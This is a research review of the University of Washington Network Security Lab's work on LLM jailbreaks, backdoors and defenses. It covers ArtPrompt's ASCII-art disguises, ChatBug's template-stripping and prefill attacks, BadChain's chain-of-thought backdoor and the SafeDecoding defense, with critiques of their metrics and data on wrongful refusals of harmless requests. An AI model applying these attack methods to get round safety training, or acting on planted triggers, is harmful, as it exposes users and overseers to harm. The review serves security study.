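# The University of Washington Network Security Lab's research on language model jailbreaks and defenses

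## The laboratory and how it measures jailbreaks

The Network Security Lab at the University of Washington in Seattle studies how attackers subvert networks and machines. Radha Poovendran, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, is its founding director. Since 2023, the lab has also worked on attacks, defenses and benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The two best-known papers are from February 2024. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that got past safety training by drawing a sensitive word in ASCII characters. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defense that changes how a model picks the first words of its answer.

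### From wireless networks to language models

Poovendran came to language models late in a long career. His staff page at the University of Washington lists his subjects as wireless and sensor network security, privacy in public wireless networks, and the security of cyber-physical systems, which are computers that control physical equipment such as vehicles and power grids. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers made him a Fellow in 2015 for his work on cyber-physical systems security. The *Radha Poovendran* page of the publication database csauthors.net lists at least 291 papers between 1999 and 2025, and their titles show that his subject changed in steps. In 2017 he and his co-authors published attacks on three of Google's machine-learning services, which rated toxic comments, labeled images and summarized videos. By 2022 they were working on backdoors, hidden behavior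 that an attacker plants in a model through tampered training data and sets off with a trigger. A backdoor detector followed in 2023, and several people who worked on it later wrote the language model papers.

The first of those papers, *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, November 2023), takes a network security approach to services in which an application sits between the user and the model. A shopping chatbot, for example, receives a question, adds product information from its own database, sends the result to the model and may edit the reply before returning it. The model's provider never sees the original question and the user never sees the raw reply, so a dishonest developer, or an intruder who has taken over the application, can rewrite messages in both directions. Even when the developer is honest, an outsider can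 bias the answers by poisoning the database. In tests on a shopping chatbot, one form of insider tampering produced the intended bias in 99% of GPT-4's responses, as judged by the researchers themselves, compared with none without tampering. The paper's defense, Shield, attaches digital signatures to messages so that the user and model can check who sent them and whether anyone has altered them.

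*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang et al., 2024) then moved the backdoor from the training data to the prompt. People often use chain-of-thought prompting, in which they show a model a few solved examples, with the reasoning written out, before asking their own question. A BadChain attacker adds a trigger to the question and a false step to the reasoning in some of the examples. The model learns the pattern, so when the trigger appears in a new question, it inserts the false step and reaches the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The attacker does not need access to the model's weights or training data, but does need control of the prompt, which a malicious prompt-writing service or someone intercepting the traffic might have.

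Across six benchmarks of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning, BadChain succeeded on average 76.6% of the time on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. The two older attacks tested for comparison never exceeded 18.3%, and two defenses based on shuffling mostly failed to stop BadChain. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. The order of the success rates fits that conclusion, but four models that differ in maker, size and training are weak evidence for a general rule.

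### People, papers and funding

Fengqing Jiang is an author of all ten safety-related papers listed below and first author of six. Luyao Niu is an author of nine. Zhangchen Xu led two of the papers, and Yuetai Li led one. All four did this work at Washington. The regular outside collaborators are Bill Yuchen Lin, then at the Allen Institute for AI; Bo Li, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and later the University of Chicago; Zhen Xiang, who led BadChain from Illinois; and Bhaskar Ramasubramanian of Western Washington University, who had also worked on the backdoor detector.

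Most of the dates and venues come from Fengqing Jiang's page in the bibliography dblp and Luyao Niu's author page in the ACL Anthology. ACL is the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the other abbreviations also refer to research conferences.

- November 2023: the study of LLM-integrated applications, later a poster at AsiaCCS 2024.
- January 2024: BadChain, ICLR 2024.
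- February 2024: SafeDecoding and ArtPrompt, both ACL 2024.
- June 2024: Magpie, a way of generating alignment training data (ICLR 2025); CleanGen, a defense against backdoors (EMNLP 2024); and ChatBug, on a weakness that comes from the fixed format of chat conversations (AAAI 2025).
- 2025: SafeChain, on the safety of models that write out long reasoning, in the Findings of ACL 2025.
- May 2025: SoSBench, a benchmark of safety on scientific knowledge, as a preprint.
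- October 2025: Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, later at ACL 2026, found that AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82% and that attempts to detect the fabrication barely beat chance.

Most of the acknowledged funding comes from US public agencies. ArtPrompt lists the most funders: the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the defense research agency DARPA, NASA, the Department of Homeland Security, IBM, Amazon and a Sloan fellowship. One NSF grant appears in ArtPrompt, SafeDecoding and BadScientist. It funds ACTION, an institute on AI agents and cyber threats whose researchers include Jiang and Poovendran.

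### How a model writes, and what a jailbreak changes

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ₋₁, it computes a score f(x) for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = exp f(xₙ) / Σ exp f(x)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable, and top-p sampling draws at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together reach p. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation, so the first words of an answer become part of the input for all the later ones. It stops when the model produces a token that marks the end or the answer reaches a length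 limit.

Safety alignment is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with others. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, adjust it according to human ratings of its responses, and have testers look for failures. This process changes the model's output probabilities so that a harmful request should make the opening of a refusal likely and the opening of a compliant answer unlikely, but the model may still have the knowledge it would need to comply.

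A jailbreak shifts the probabilities back. Xu and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimization problem in which the attacker chooses the input x₁ … xₙ₋₁ to maximize the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, where the response must belong to a set H of texts that serve the attacker's purpose. The formula is exact except for H. Nobody can list every harmful answer to a request, so an experimenter needs a stand-in for H, and the choice of stand-in matters a great deal.

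Attackers also differ in their access to the model. Attackers with white-box access have the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and can calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack from 2023, uses such calculations to search for token sequences that stop the model from refusing. Attackers with black-box access can only send text and read the reply, as any customer of a commercial model can. PAIR, a black-box attack also from 2023, uses a second language model to revise the prompt repeatedly, while DeepInception wraps the request in nested fictional scenes. ArtPrompt and BadChain also need only black-box access. OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-3.5, so any GCG result on that model must use token sequences optimized on a different one.

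### What counts as a success

A judge, an automatic test of whether a response is harmful, stands in for H. The lab's 2024 papers use two judges. One checks the response against a list of refusal phrases, such as an apology followed by "I cannot". A response that contains any of them counts as a refusal, and every other response counts as an answer. The other judge is GPT-4, which scores the response's harmfulness from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm).

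Jiang and colleagues build three measures from these for ArtPrompt:

- the helpful rate, which is the share of requests not refused according to the phrase list;
- the average harmfulness score;
- the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of responses with a score of exactly 5.

They set the threshold at 5 because judging success is often subjective and, in their view, models label extreme harm consistently. A response that GPT-4 scores 4 therefore counts as a failed attack.

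SafeDecoding defines ASR differently, as the share of requests whose responses contain no refusal phrase. ArtPrompt calls this measure the helpful rate. Xu and colleagues knew that it counts off-topic responses that neither refuse nor help, so they also report the average score GPT-4 gives the responses.

ArtPrompt's results for older attacks suggest that the two judges often disagree and that the definitions therefore matter. The paper tested each attack on 2023 models, using 50 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set.

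| Attack and model | Not refused (phrase list) | Average harmfulness score | Scored 5 (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on GPT-3.5 | 30% | 3.36 | 54% |
| DeepInception on GPT-4 | 100% | 1.30 | 0% |

For GCG, 15 of the 50 responses counted as answers under the phrase list, while GPT-4 rated 27 extremely harmful, the top score of 5. If both methods were applied to the same responses, at least 12 contained a refusal phrase and still received a 5. The model may have apologized or added a disclaimer and then complied, or GPT-4 may have scored too harshly, and the totals alone can't distinguish these explanations. GPT-4's scores were sharply divided, with the 23 responses below 5 averaging only about 1.4.

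DeepInception on GPT-4 shows the opposite error. None of the 50 responses contained a refusal phrase, so the attack's ASR is 100% by SafeDecoding's definition, but none scored 5, so its ASR is zero by ArtPrompt's. The average score was 1.30, a total of only 15 points above the minimum across all responses, so at least 35 must have scored 1. GPT-4 seems to have continued the fiction while providing almost nothing useful.

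The choice of measure can also change how attacks rank. Averaged over the five models in the ArtPrompt experiment, DeepInception has a helpful rate of 80%, compared with 45% for PAIR and 27% for GCG. If only scores of 5 count, PAIR ranks first at 28%, followed by GCG at 26% and DeepInception at 22%.

The same distortion can affect evaluations of defenses. One method that Xu and colleagues compared with their own is retokenization, which splits the words of a prompt into unusual pieces. On Llama 2 under DeepInception, it raised the ASR from 10% to 40%, while the average harmfulness score fell slightly, from 1.18 to 1.16. An average of 1.16 means that at most 16% of the responses scored above 1, so GPT-4 judged more than half of the supposed successes harmless. Measured by the phrase list alone, the defense would seem to have made the model four times as easy to break.

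GPT-4's scores are not fully reliable either, and the lab's 2023 study gives some reason for caution about model judges in general. In that study, Jiang and colleagues checked responses both by hand and with GPT-3.5. On biased product advice, GPT-3.5's figures were lower than the human ones for every attack, with the widest gap at 67% against 99%. On toxic content, the two matched in all but one case, where GPT-3.5's figure was higher, at 94% against 88%. Toxic language is probably easier to recognize than a slanted recommendation. Harmful instructions may be harder to judge than either, because a judge has to tell a usable answer from one that only sounds usable.

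ASR figures from different papers cannot be compared directly. SafeDecoding and ArtPrompt appeared in the same month and share four authors, but an ASR of 40% means something different in each. BadChain's 97.0% differs even more, because it measures corrupted reasoning and involves no refusal. Comparisons within a single table are safer, since one judge has scored every attack on the same requests, although with 50 requests a single response changes the rate by two percentage points.

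## ArtPrompt and ChatBug as tests of what safety training covers

ArtPrompt and ChatBug test whether a model still refuses a harmful request in a form its safety training may not have covered. ArtPrompt disguises a word in the request. ChatBug keeps the request's wording but changes the chat template, the fixed format that marks who is speaking in a conversation.

### The argument behind ArtPrompt

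Jiang and colleagues start from the claim that safety training treats text as carrying meaning only through its words, when layout can carry meaning too. For example, a reader sees a large B made of asterisks as a B, although the asterisks mean nothing by themselves. If the word most likely to trigger a refusal appears only as a drawing like this, the model may not react to it. The rest of the request is in ordinary language, and the model can often infer the drawn word from that context and answer the request.

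The point about layout is the easiest to accept. *ASCIIBench* (2025), a later benchmark, also treats the characters in such drawings as visual building blocks and notes that models' general training data includes ASCII art. The claim about safety training is harder to check because the makers of the closed models do not publish their safety training data. The rest of the argument contains a tension, since a model has to miss the word when it decides whether to refuse, yet understand it well enough to give a useful answer.

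### How well models read drawn text

To measure recognition, Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called the Vision-in-Text Challenge (ViTC). One part has 8,424 single characters: 36 letters and digits, each in 234 fonts. The other has 8,000 sequences of two to four characters in ten fonts, and 80% of these are only two characters long. Accuracy counts answers that are right in full. The average match ratio (AMR) gives partial credit:

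AMR = (1/|D|) Σ M(y, ŷ) / length(y)

Here D is the set of samples, y is the correct sequence, ŷ is the model's answer and M is the number of characters that match. A model that reads "a7c" as "a1c" scores 0 for accuracy and 2/3 for match ratio.

GPT-4 did best, correctly identifying 25.19% of single characters and 3.26% of sequences. Random guessing among 36 characters would be right about 3% of the time for single characters. The smallest Llama 2 model identified 1.01% of single characters and the largest 10.04%. Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning helped only a little.

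The match ratios look less reliable. One version of GPT-3.5 scored 54.39% on the sequences but got almost none of them completely right. An answer of the right length with at least one error can match at most one character of two, two of three or three of four. With ViTC's mix of lengths, such answers would average at most about 53.75%. The scoring probably gave credit to answers with extra characters, which would also explain how a model that recognized only 10.64% of single characters seemed to recognize half of those in sequences.

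Other studies also found that language models read ASCII art poorly. *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which language models solved 8% of reasoning tasks about ASCII art and people solved 94%. But accuracy depends heavily on the font. In *ArtPerception*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models from 2024 on random sequences of four to ten letters. Llama 3 8B read 64.5% of the sequences exactly in its best font and close to none in many others.

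### What the attack achieved

Jiang and colleagues used the 50 AdvBench requests and the five models described earlier to compare ArtPrompt with plain requests and four older attacks: GCG, PAIR, DeepInception and AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm. They ran ArtPrompt both with a single font and in an "Ensemble" setting that leaves the choice of font open. The rates below count only responses that GPT-4 scored 5.

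| Model (2023 versions) | ArtPrompt, one font | ArtPrompt, Ensemble | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 78% | 54% (GCG) |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 32% | 30% (PAIR) |
| Claude 2 | 20% | 52% | 4% (GCG) |
| Gemini Pro | 60% | 76% | 78% (DeepInception) |
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 20% | 36% (AutoDAN) |
| Average | 36% | 52% | 28% (PAIR) |

PAIR also beat ArtPrompt on Llama 2, at 22%. The differences on GPT-4 and Gemini are one response each, so ArtPrompt clearly won only on GPT-3.5 and Claude.

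The 52% average probably can't be compared fairly with the older attacks' results. Jiang and colleagues don't state how many attempts they made per request in the Ensemble setting or how they combined them, but the rates make sense only if a request counts as a success when any of several drawings works. They call this one iteration because an attacker can send all the versions at once. Yang and colleagues put the maximum at 150 queries per request for ArtPrompt, 90 for PAIR and 2 for DeepInception, partly by estimating from the published code. GCG and AutoDAN were at a different disadvantage on the four closed models, where Jiang and colleagues could only reuse prompts optimized on other models.

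The single-font average of 36% is a fairer comparison with PAIR's 28%, although it also favors ArtPrompt slightly because the researchers picked the font with the highest ASR. A rerun by Yang and colleagues gives some outside support. On 160 requests and four open models from 2024, ArtPrompt averaged 23%, the highest of the six existing methods they tried, and the next highest averaged 21%. They did not test PAIR.

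Jiang and colleagues also tested three defenses. A filter that blocks improbable-looking text lowered the Ensemble average only to 50%, and retokenization left it at 52%. Having GPT-3.5 paraphrase the input first lowered it to 39%, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude's rate fell from 52% to 8%, while GPT-4's rose from 32% to 36% and Llama 2's from 20% to 30%.

### Whether poor reading causes the weakness

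Teaching GPT-3.5 to read the drawings only slightly reduced its compliance with ArtPrompt, though refusals should have returned if the model complied because it could not read the drawings. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 60% of the single-character drawings, which raised its recognition of the remaining characters from 10.26% to 71.54%. The share of ArtPrompt responses scoring 5 fell from 72% to 64%, while the share scoring 4 rose from 8% to 10%.

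They take the drop as a sign that such training could reduce the vulnerability, but it is weak evidence. Eight percentage points is four requests out of 50, and the standard error of the difference is about nine points if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The experiment also had no control model fine-tuned on unrelated data, and fine-tuning can change a model's safety by itself. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, report that after Llama 3.1 70B was fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, its ASR under one attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6%.

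Even if the drop is real, the attack kept most of its success after a sevenfold improvement in reading. One possible reason is that a model that reads better has more chance to notice a forbidden word but is also better at following the disguised request. Jiang and colleagues' results point to the second effect. When they used fonts that all the models read badly, the Ensemble average fell from 52% to 38%, and a harder layout lowered it to 31%. If the attack worked because models failed to read the word, harder drawings should have worked at least as well.

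Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on Llama 3 8B. Across eight ways of presenting the drawings, reading accuracy correlated with attack success rate (r = 0.72) and more strongly with the average harmfulness score (r = 0.80). Its correlation with refusal was weaker and not statistically significant. The result comes from only eight settings on one model, but it suggests that how well the model reads the drawings mostly affects the quality of its answer.

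In a sample response in the ArtPrompt paper, GPT-4 correctly spells out the hidden eleven-letter word in plain letters and then complies. The model had clearly recognized the word before it answered, so the more likely problem is that safety training had not taught it to refuse requests that arrive this way. The example supports Jiang and colleagues' broader claim about the limits of safety training, but not their emphasis on poor recognition. One chosen example cannot show how often this happens.

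### ASCII art and newer models

Yang and colleagues also tested the presentation that worked best on Llama 3 on three commercial models, with one query per request. The ASR was 61% on DeepSeek-V3, 41% on GPT-4o and 25% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Adding Microsoft's content filter lowered these rates to 36%, 25% and 10%. Yang and colleagues don't report rates for the same requests asked plainly of these models, so it is unclear how much the drawings contributed. This matters because on Mistral 7B, one of the open models they tested, plain requests already succeeded 45% of the time, slightly more often than ArtPrompt at 42.5%.

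These models are now old, so the results are little evidence of how the models of late 2026 would respond. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. In newer work on other disguises, Li and colleagues found that attacks using Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, multiplied the ASR on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking by 4.4. That model, from September 2025, was otherwise among the safest they tested. Some of the attacks combined Base64 with other tricks, so the encoding may not account for the whole increase.

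### ChatBug and the chat template

A chat model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens. Special tokens mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. Developers train the model on conversations in this format, and the user normally supplies only the message. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that users don't have to follow the format the model was trained to follow. In a format mismatch, someone who controls the whole string leaves out or replaces the markers. In a message overflow, the user writes past the end of their own turn and supplies the first words of the model's answer, so the model continues a reply that has already begun to comply.

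ChatBug found that removing the markers raised the probability of a chosen harmful response by a factor of about 10¹⁰ over its first ten tokens, averaged over 50 requests. Because token probabilities multiply, an average tenfold increase at each token would be enough to produce that.

The main test ran all 520 AdvBench requests on eight models and scored the responses with two judges, a list of refusal phrases and Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to classify harmful text. Each pair of figures below gives the share not refused, then the share judged harmful. The last column gives the highest rate under each judge, and the two rates sometimes come from different versions of the attack.

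| Model | Plain request | Highest rates with ChatBug |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.6% / 3.7% | 98.8% / 95.2% |
| Mistral | 24.0% / 22.9% | 96.2% / 90.4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.4% / 0.0% | 51.0% / 36.4% |
| Llama 3 | 1.1% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% / 6.3% | 86.5% / 77.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.2% / 2.1% | 95.0% / 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.2% / 0.0% | 90.6% / 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.4% / 0.0% | 68.3% / 48.1% |

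Llama 3's 100% comes from a version that prepares five openings for each request, so repeated attempts may have helped here as well. But they cannot explain much of the result, because using the same opening for every request already avoided refusal for 92.1% of requests, and Llama Guard judged 84.2% of the responses harmful.

Exploiting the weakness together with ArtPrompt also worked better than either attack alone. On Llama 2, ArtPrompt alone avoided refusal 73.1% of the time, but only 5.77% of the responses were judged harmful. Removing the template markers as well raised the harmful share to 94.0%, compared with 12.7% for removing the markers without ArtPrompt.

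### Is the template the cause?

Jiang and colleagues argue that ChatBug can explain the success of several earlier attacks, including GCG. This fits attacks that write the start of the model's answer directly. It fits GCG less well, because GCG puts its tokens inside the user's message and leaves the template intact. Both GCG and message overflow aim for an answer that opens by agreeing. But Jiang and colleagues also treat the two as separate in their own experiment, where adding a message overflow to GCG raised the share of requests that Llama 2 did not refuse from 41.5% to 78.7%.

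Some of the format mismatch results are evidence against the template being the root cause. Removing Llama 3's markers let 65.4% of requests past refusal, but replacing its template with each of two others let through only 1.2% and 1.3%, about the same as for plain requests. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over between templates. If so, Llama 3's refusals do not depend on its exact format, though they may depend on some sign that the text is a conversation.

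A rival explanation for message overflow is that safety training is shallow, mostly teaching a model to begin with a refusal and leaving it poorly prepared when its answer has begun some other way. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) cites this as a reason prefill attacks work so well. A comparison by Li and colleagues on 32 open models helps connect the two explanations. They placed the same kind of misleading text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. At the end of the message, it raised the average ASR by 5.0 percentage points for models answering directly and 2.8 for models reasoning first. At the start of the reply, the increases were 41.4 and 34.6 points.

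The boundary set by the template matters a great deal, as one would expect from ChatBug's argument. But Li and colleagues attribute this to developers training models to be wary of what users write, and rarely of text already in their own reply. The lab's own finding also supports this explanation, since further training on such cases removed most of the effect without any change to the template. ChatBug is best understood as a description of how an attacker exploits the template, while shallow training is the more likely reason the attack succeeds.

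### Which interfaces are still open

In 2024, OpenAI's own interface did not let users alter the template or begin the model's answer, but Microsoft's Azure service allowed both for GPT-3.5. Anthropic let users begin the answer, a feature it called prefilling. It recommended prefilling in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* for skipping preambles and enforcing output formats. A provider might hesitate to remove the feature because of these uses.

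Li and colleagues tested commercial models again in a January 2026 paper. On AdvBench, supplying the start of the answer raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 75.8% on Gemini 3 Pro and from 1.7% to 59.6% on DeepSeek V3.2. The rate stayed at 0.2% on GPT-5.2. It rose only from 1.9% to 3.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though that model's interface still accepted prefilled answers, so a provider can apparently make a model resist this attack without blocking them.

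Anthropic has since stopped supporting prefilling on some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic gave no safety reason in its release notes. On models without support, a request with a prefilled answer returns an error, according to Anthropic's interface reference.

Developers of open-weight models have no such option, because anyone who runs a model locally controls the entire string. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 of these models with 23 kinds of prefilled opening and found all of them vulnerable. They counted an attack as successful only when two judge models agreed, and they gave plain requests the same number of attempts, a control that ArtPrompt's Ensemble comparison lacked. When the attacker could try every opening, the success rate approached 100% on nearly all the large recent models. The most resistant of those, Qwen3-Next Thinking, gave harmful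 answers to 75% of the requests.

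## SafeDecoding and CleanGen, defenses that act while the model writes

SafeDecoding tries to defend the opening words of a response, which prefill attacks exploit. It changes how those words are picked, then lets the model write normally. CleanGen, published four months later, checks every token against a second model for signs of a backdoor. Neither defense changes the weights of the model it protects.

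### The observation behind SafeDecoding

Xu and colleagues looked at the probabilities models give to the first tokens of an answer during a successful jailbreak. In their example, Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, receives a GCG prompt, and "Sure" is by far the most likely opening. "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, are still among the top candidates, but greedy decoding doesn't choose them because it always takes the most likely token.

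Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has some inherent awareness of the attack. A nonzero probability alone would be weak evidence, since softmax gives one to every token in the vocabulary. The high rank is stronger evidence, although "I" and "As" can also begin a helpful answer. An experiment in *SecDecoding* also supports the conclusion. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) forced answers to 100 jailbreak prompts to begin with chosen words. Beginning with "I'm" lowered the ASR from 85% to 19% on Qwen2 7B and from 85% to 38% on Vicuna. They judged the answers using a list of refusal phrases, which favors answers that begin like a refusal, so the real drop may be smaller.

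### How it picks the first two tokens

SafeDecoding needs an expert model, a copy of the original fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. To make one, Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, had the original model answer each twice, and used GPT-4 to keep only the refusals. Fine-tuning on these examples, at most 72, took less than a minute. The researchers avoided public training data because it could change the model's usual wording, and the method relies on the two models sharing likely tokens.

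At each step, both models read the same text and rank the possible next tokens. The program compares the top k tokens on each list, raising k until the lists share at least c = 5 tokens, and discards everything else. Each remaining token x then gets a new score:

P(x) = p_original(x) + α [p_expert(x) − p_original(x)]

If α were 0, the score would be the original model's probability for the token, and if α were 1, it would be the expert's. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which makes the score 3p_expert − 2p_original. This goes well beyond using the expert's probabilities alone, since a higher probability under the original model now lowers a token's score.

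The invented probabilities below show the effect on two candidate tokens. Each pair gives "Sure" first and "Sorry" second.

| Case | Original | Expert | New scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80 | −1.10, 2.20 | Refuses |
| Harmless request | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.25 | Answers |
| Harmless request, warier expert | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.30 | −0.05, 0.70 | Refuses |

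With the warier expert, both models give "Sure" the higher probability, yet the combination refuses. When α is 3, "Sure" wins only if its lead under the expert is more than two-thirds of its lead under the original. Its lead under the original is 0.60, so it would need a lead of more than 0.40 under the expert, but it has only 0.15. *CoGate* (2026), a paper on generating secure code, makes a general criticism that applies here: a difference or ratio between two models does not show whether the expert itself is confident.

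The new scores can be negative, so they are not probabilities. Xu and colleagues write only that they normalize the values to add up to one, but dividing −1.10 and 2.20 by their sum would give −1 and 2. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, mention softmax as one way to normalize them, which would give "Sorry" a probability of about 96% in the harmful case. The normalization method doesn't affect greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used by default, because greedy decoding depends only on the order of the scores. It would matter with random sampling, because softmax would give "Sorry" a probability of about 46% even in the harmless case, where greedy decoding answers.

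The program repeats this for the first m = 2 tokens, and the original model then continues alone. Xu and colleagues focused on the opening because earlier work on GCG had found that an agreeable opening is enough to produce a harmful answer. Stopping early also saves time and keeps the expert from making the whole response too cautious.

### What the first tests found

Xu and colleagues tried six attacks on five open models with about seven billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2, Guanaco, Falcon and Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama 2. The table gives results for four of the attacks on Vicuna. For each attack, it lists the ASR measured with the phrase list, then the average harmfulness score given by GPT-4. MT-Bench rates answers to ordinary requests from 1 to 10.

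| Test on Vicuna | No defense | Expert alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% / 4.70 | 8% / 1.16 | 4% / 1.12 |
| AutoDAN | 88% / 4.92 | 8% / 1.08 | 0% / 1.08 |
| PAIR | 88% / 4.66 | 18% / 1.34 | 4% / 1.22 |
| DeepInception | 100% / 3.62 | 0% / 1.04 | 0% / 1.08 |
| MT-Bench | 6.70 | 3.46 | 6.63 |

Xu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning alone is not a sufficient defense, but their fine-tuned expert model is nearly as safe as the full SafeDecoding method by harmfulness scores. SafeDecoding has a clearer advantage in helpfulness, because the expert alone refuses many harmless requests.

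SafeDecoding increased the time per token by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. Llama 2 already resisted most of the attacks. SafeDecoding lowered the model's highest attack success rate from 32% to 4%, while its MT-Bench score fell from 6.38 to 6.07.

Judging responses by a list of refusal phrases favors SafeDecoding, which works by making those phrases more likely. GPT-4's harmfulness scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, confirm the improvement on Vicuna but not on Guanaco under DeepInception, where the ASR fell from 100% to 2% but the average score fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. Even if the 2% of responses without a refusal phrase all scored 5, more than a third of all responses must have contained one and still scored above 1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes refused and then complied. They call this rare, but it happened in 31 of 250 responses, and 12% is a high rate for a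 safety measure.

Dolphin remained vulnerable with SafeDecoding. Its attack success rate (ASR) under DeepInception stayed at 100%, and its harmfulness score rose from 3.04 to 3.60. Dolphin is an uncensored model, so it may have too little tendency to refuse for SafeDecoding to amplify.

The method also requires access to the model's weights to train the expert and change the decoding. A company can use it on its own service, but someone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

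### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (June 2024) that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. This shallowness probably lets ChatBug succeed, and it explains why controlling two tokens can be enough to defend a model. It also implies that SafeDecoding will fail when an attacker has already written the opening of the response.

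The lab's ChatBug paper, from the same month, supports that prediction. Jiang and colleagues tested three defenses on Vicuna: SafeDecoding, Self-Reminder (which adds an instruction to behave responsibly), and adversarial training (which fine-tunes the model on examples of the attacks). Each pair below gives the share of requests not refused, then the share of responses that Llama Guard 2 classified as harmful.

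| Countermeasure | Template markers removed | Fixed opening supplied | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% / 40.4% | 98.5% / 89.4% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 23.3% / 16.3% | 78.8% / 63.3% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 75.4% / 55.0% | 96.2% / 90.0% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 epochs | 1.3% / 2.6% | 26.3% / 23.1% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 epochs | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.9% / 1.9% | 6.02 |

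SafeDecoding made almost no difference when the attacker supplied the opening of the model's reply, and it lowered the MT-Bench score more than even the longer adversarial training did. Jiang and colleagues describe the fall from 6.28 to 6.02 as a significant loss of performance. Xu and colleagues, a group with most of the same members, had described a slightly larger fall on Llama 2 as leaving its usefulness largely intact. Adversarial training looks like the better choice here, but the researchers trained on 60% of their attack examples and tested on the other 40%, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work against unfamiliar attacks.

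Wang, Zhu and Cheng later confirmed SafeDecoding's weakness using 330 harmful requests, with another model as judge. When they supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate with SafeDecoding was 68.8% on Vicuna and about 34% on Llama 2 7B, practically the same as with no defense. The expert model had probably never learned to stop and refuse after a harmful opening, because all its training examples were refusals from the start.

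This is also the closest available test against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and designs the attack around it. Xu and colleagues expected such attacks and suggested choosing α and m at random. That would make the defense harder to predict, but slightly changing α or m would not train the expert model to recover.

Other work, such as the longer adversarial training in ChatBug, suggests that deeper protection is possible. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response, averaged over three models. It also made the models more resistant to supplied openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models still carry an internal signal of harm well into a harmful answer. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the tokens that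 normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. This fits Xu and colleagues' idea that a model has some awareness of the attack, and suggests that a defense could use that awareness later than the second token.

### Refusing too much

Wang, Zhu and Cheng also tested SafeDecoding on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 20.0% to 28.4% according to a judge model, and from 26.8% to 65.6% according to a phrase list. The large gap between the two measures suggests that many responses opened with refusal words and then answered anyway. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern after harmful requests, but with harmless requests it makes the defense look worse than it is.

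SafeDecoding's harm to ordinary use varies widely by model and task. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Vicuna's score fell from 24.6 to 15.5, while Llama 2 13B lost less than one point. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a much larger loss on an uncensored Llama 3 8B, where SafeDecoding lowered the average ASR over seven attacks from 63% to 3% but also lowered the model's helpfulness rating from 4.37 to 2.29 out of 5. Much of that apparent safety may come from the model becoming less useful in general.

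SafeDecoding did little for the two largest models in that study, both uncensored. The average attack success rate fell only from 88% to 79% on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and from 90% to 71% on Llama 3 70B. Both groups that ran these tests were promoting a rival method, and Wang, Liu and colleagues relied on a phrase list, so independent replication would help. But bias toward their own methods would not easily explain why the results differed so widely between models.

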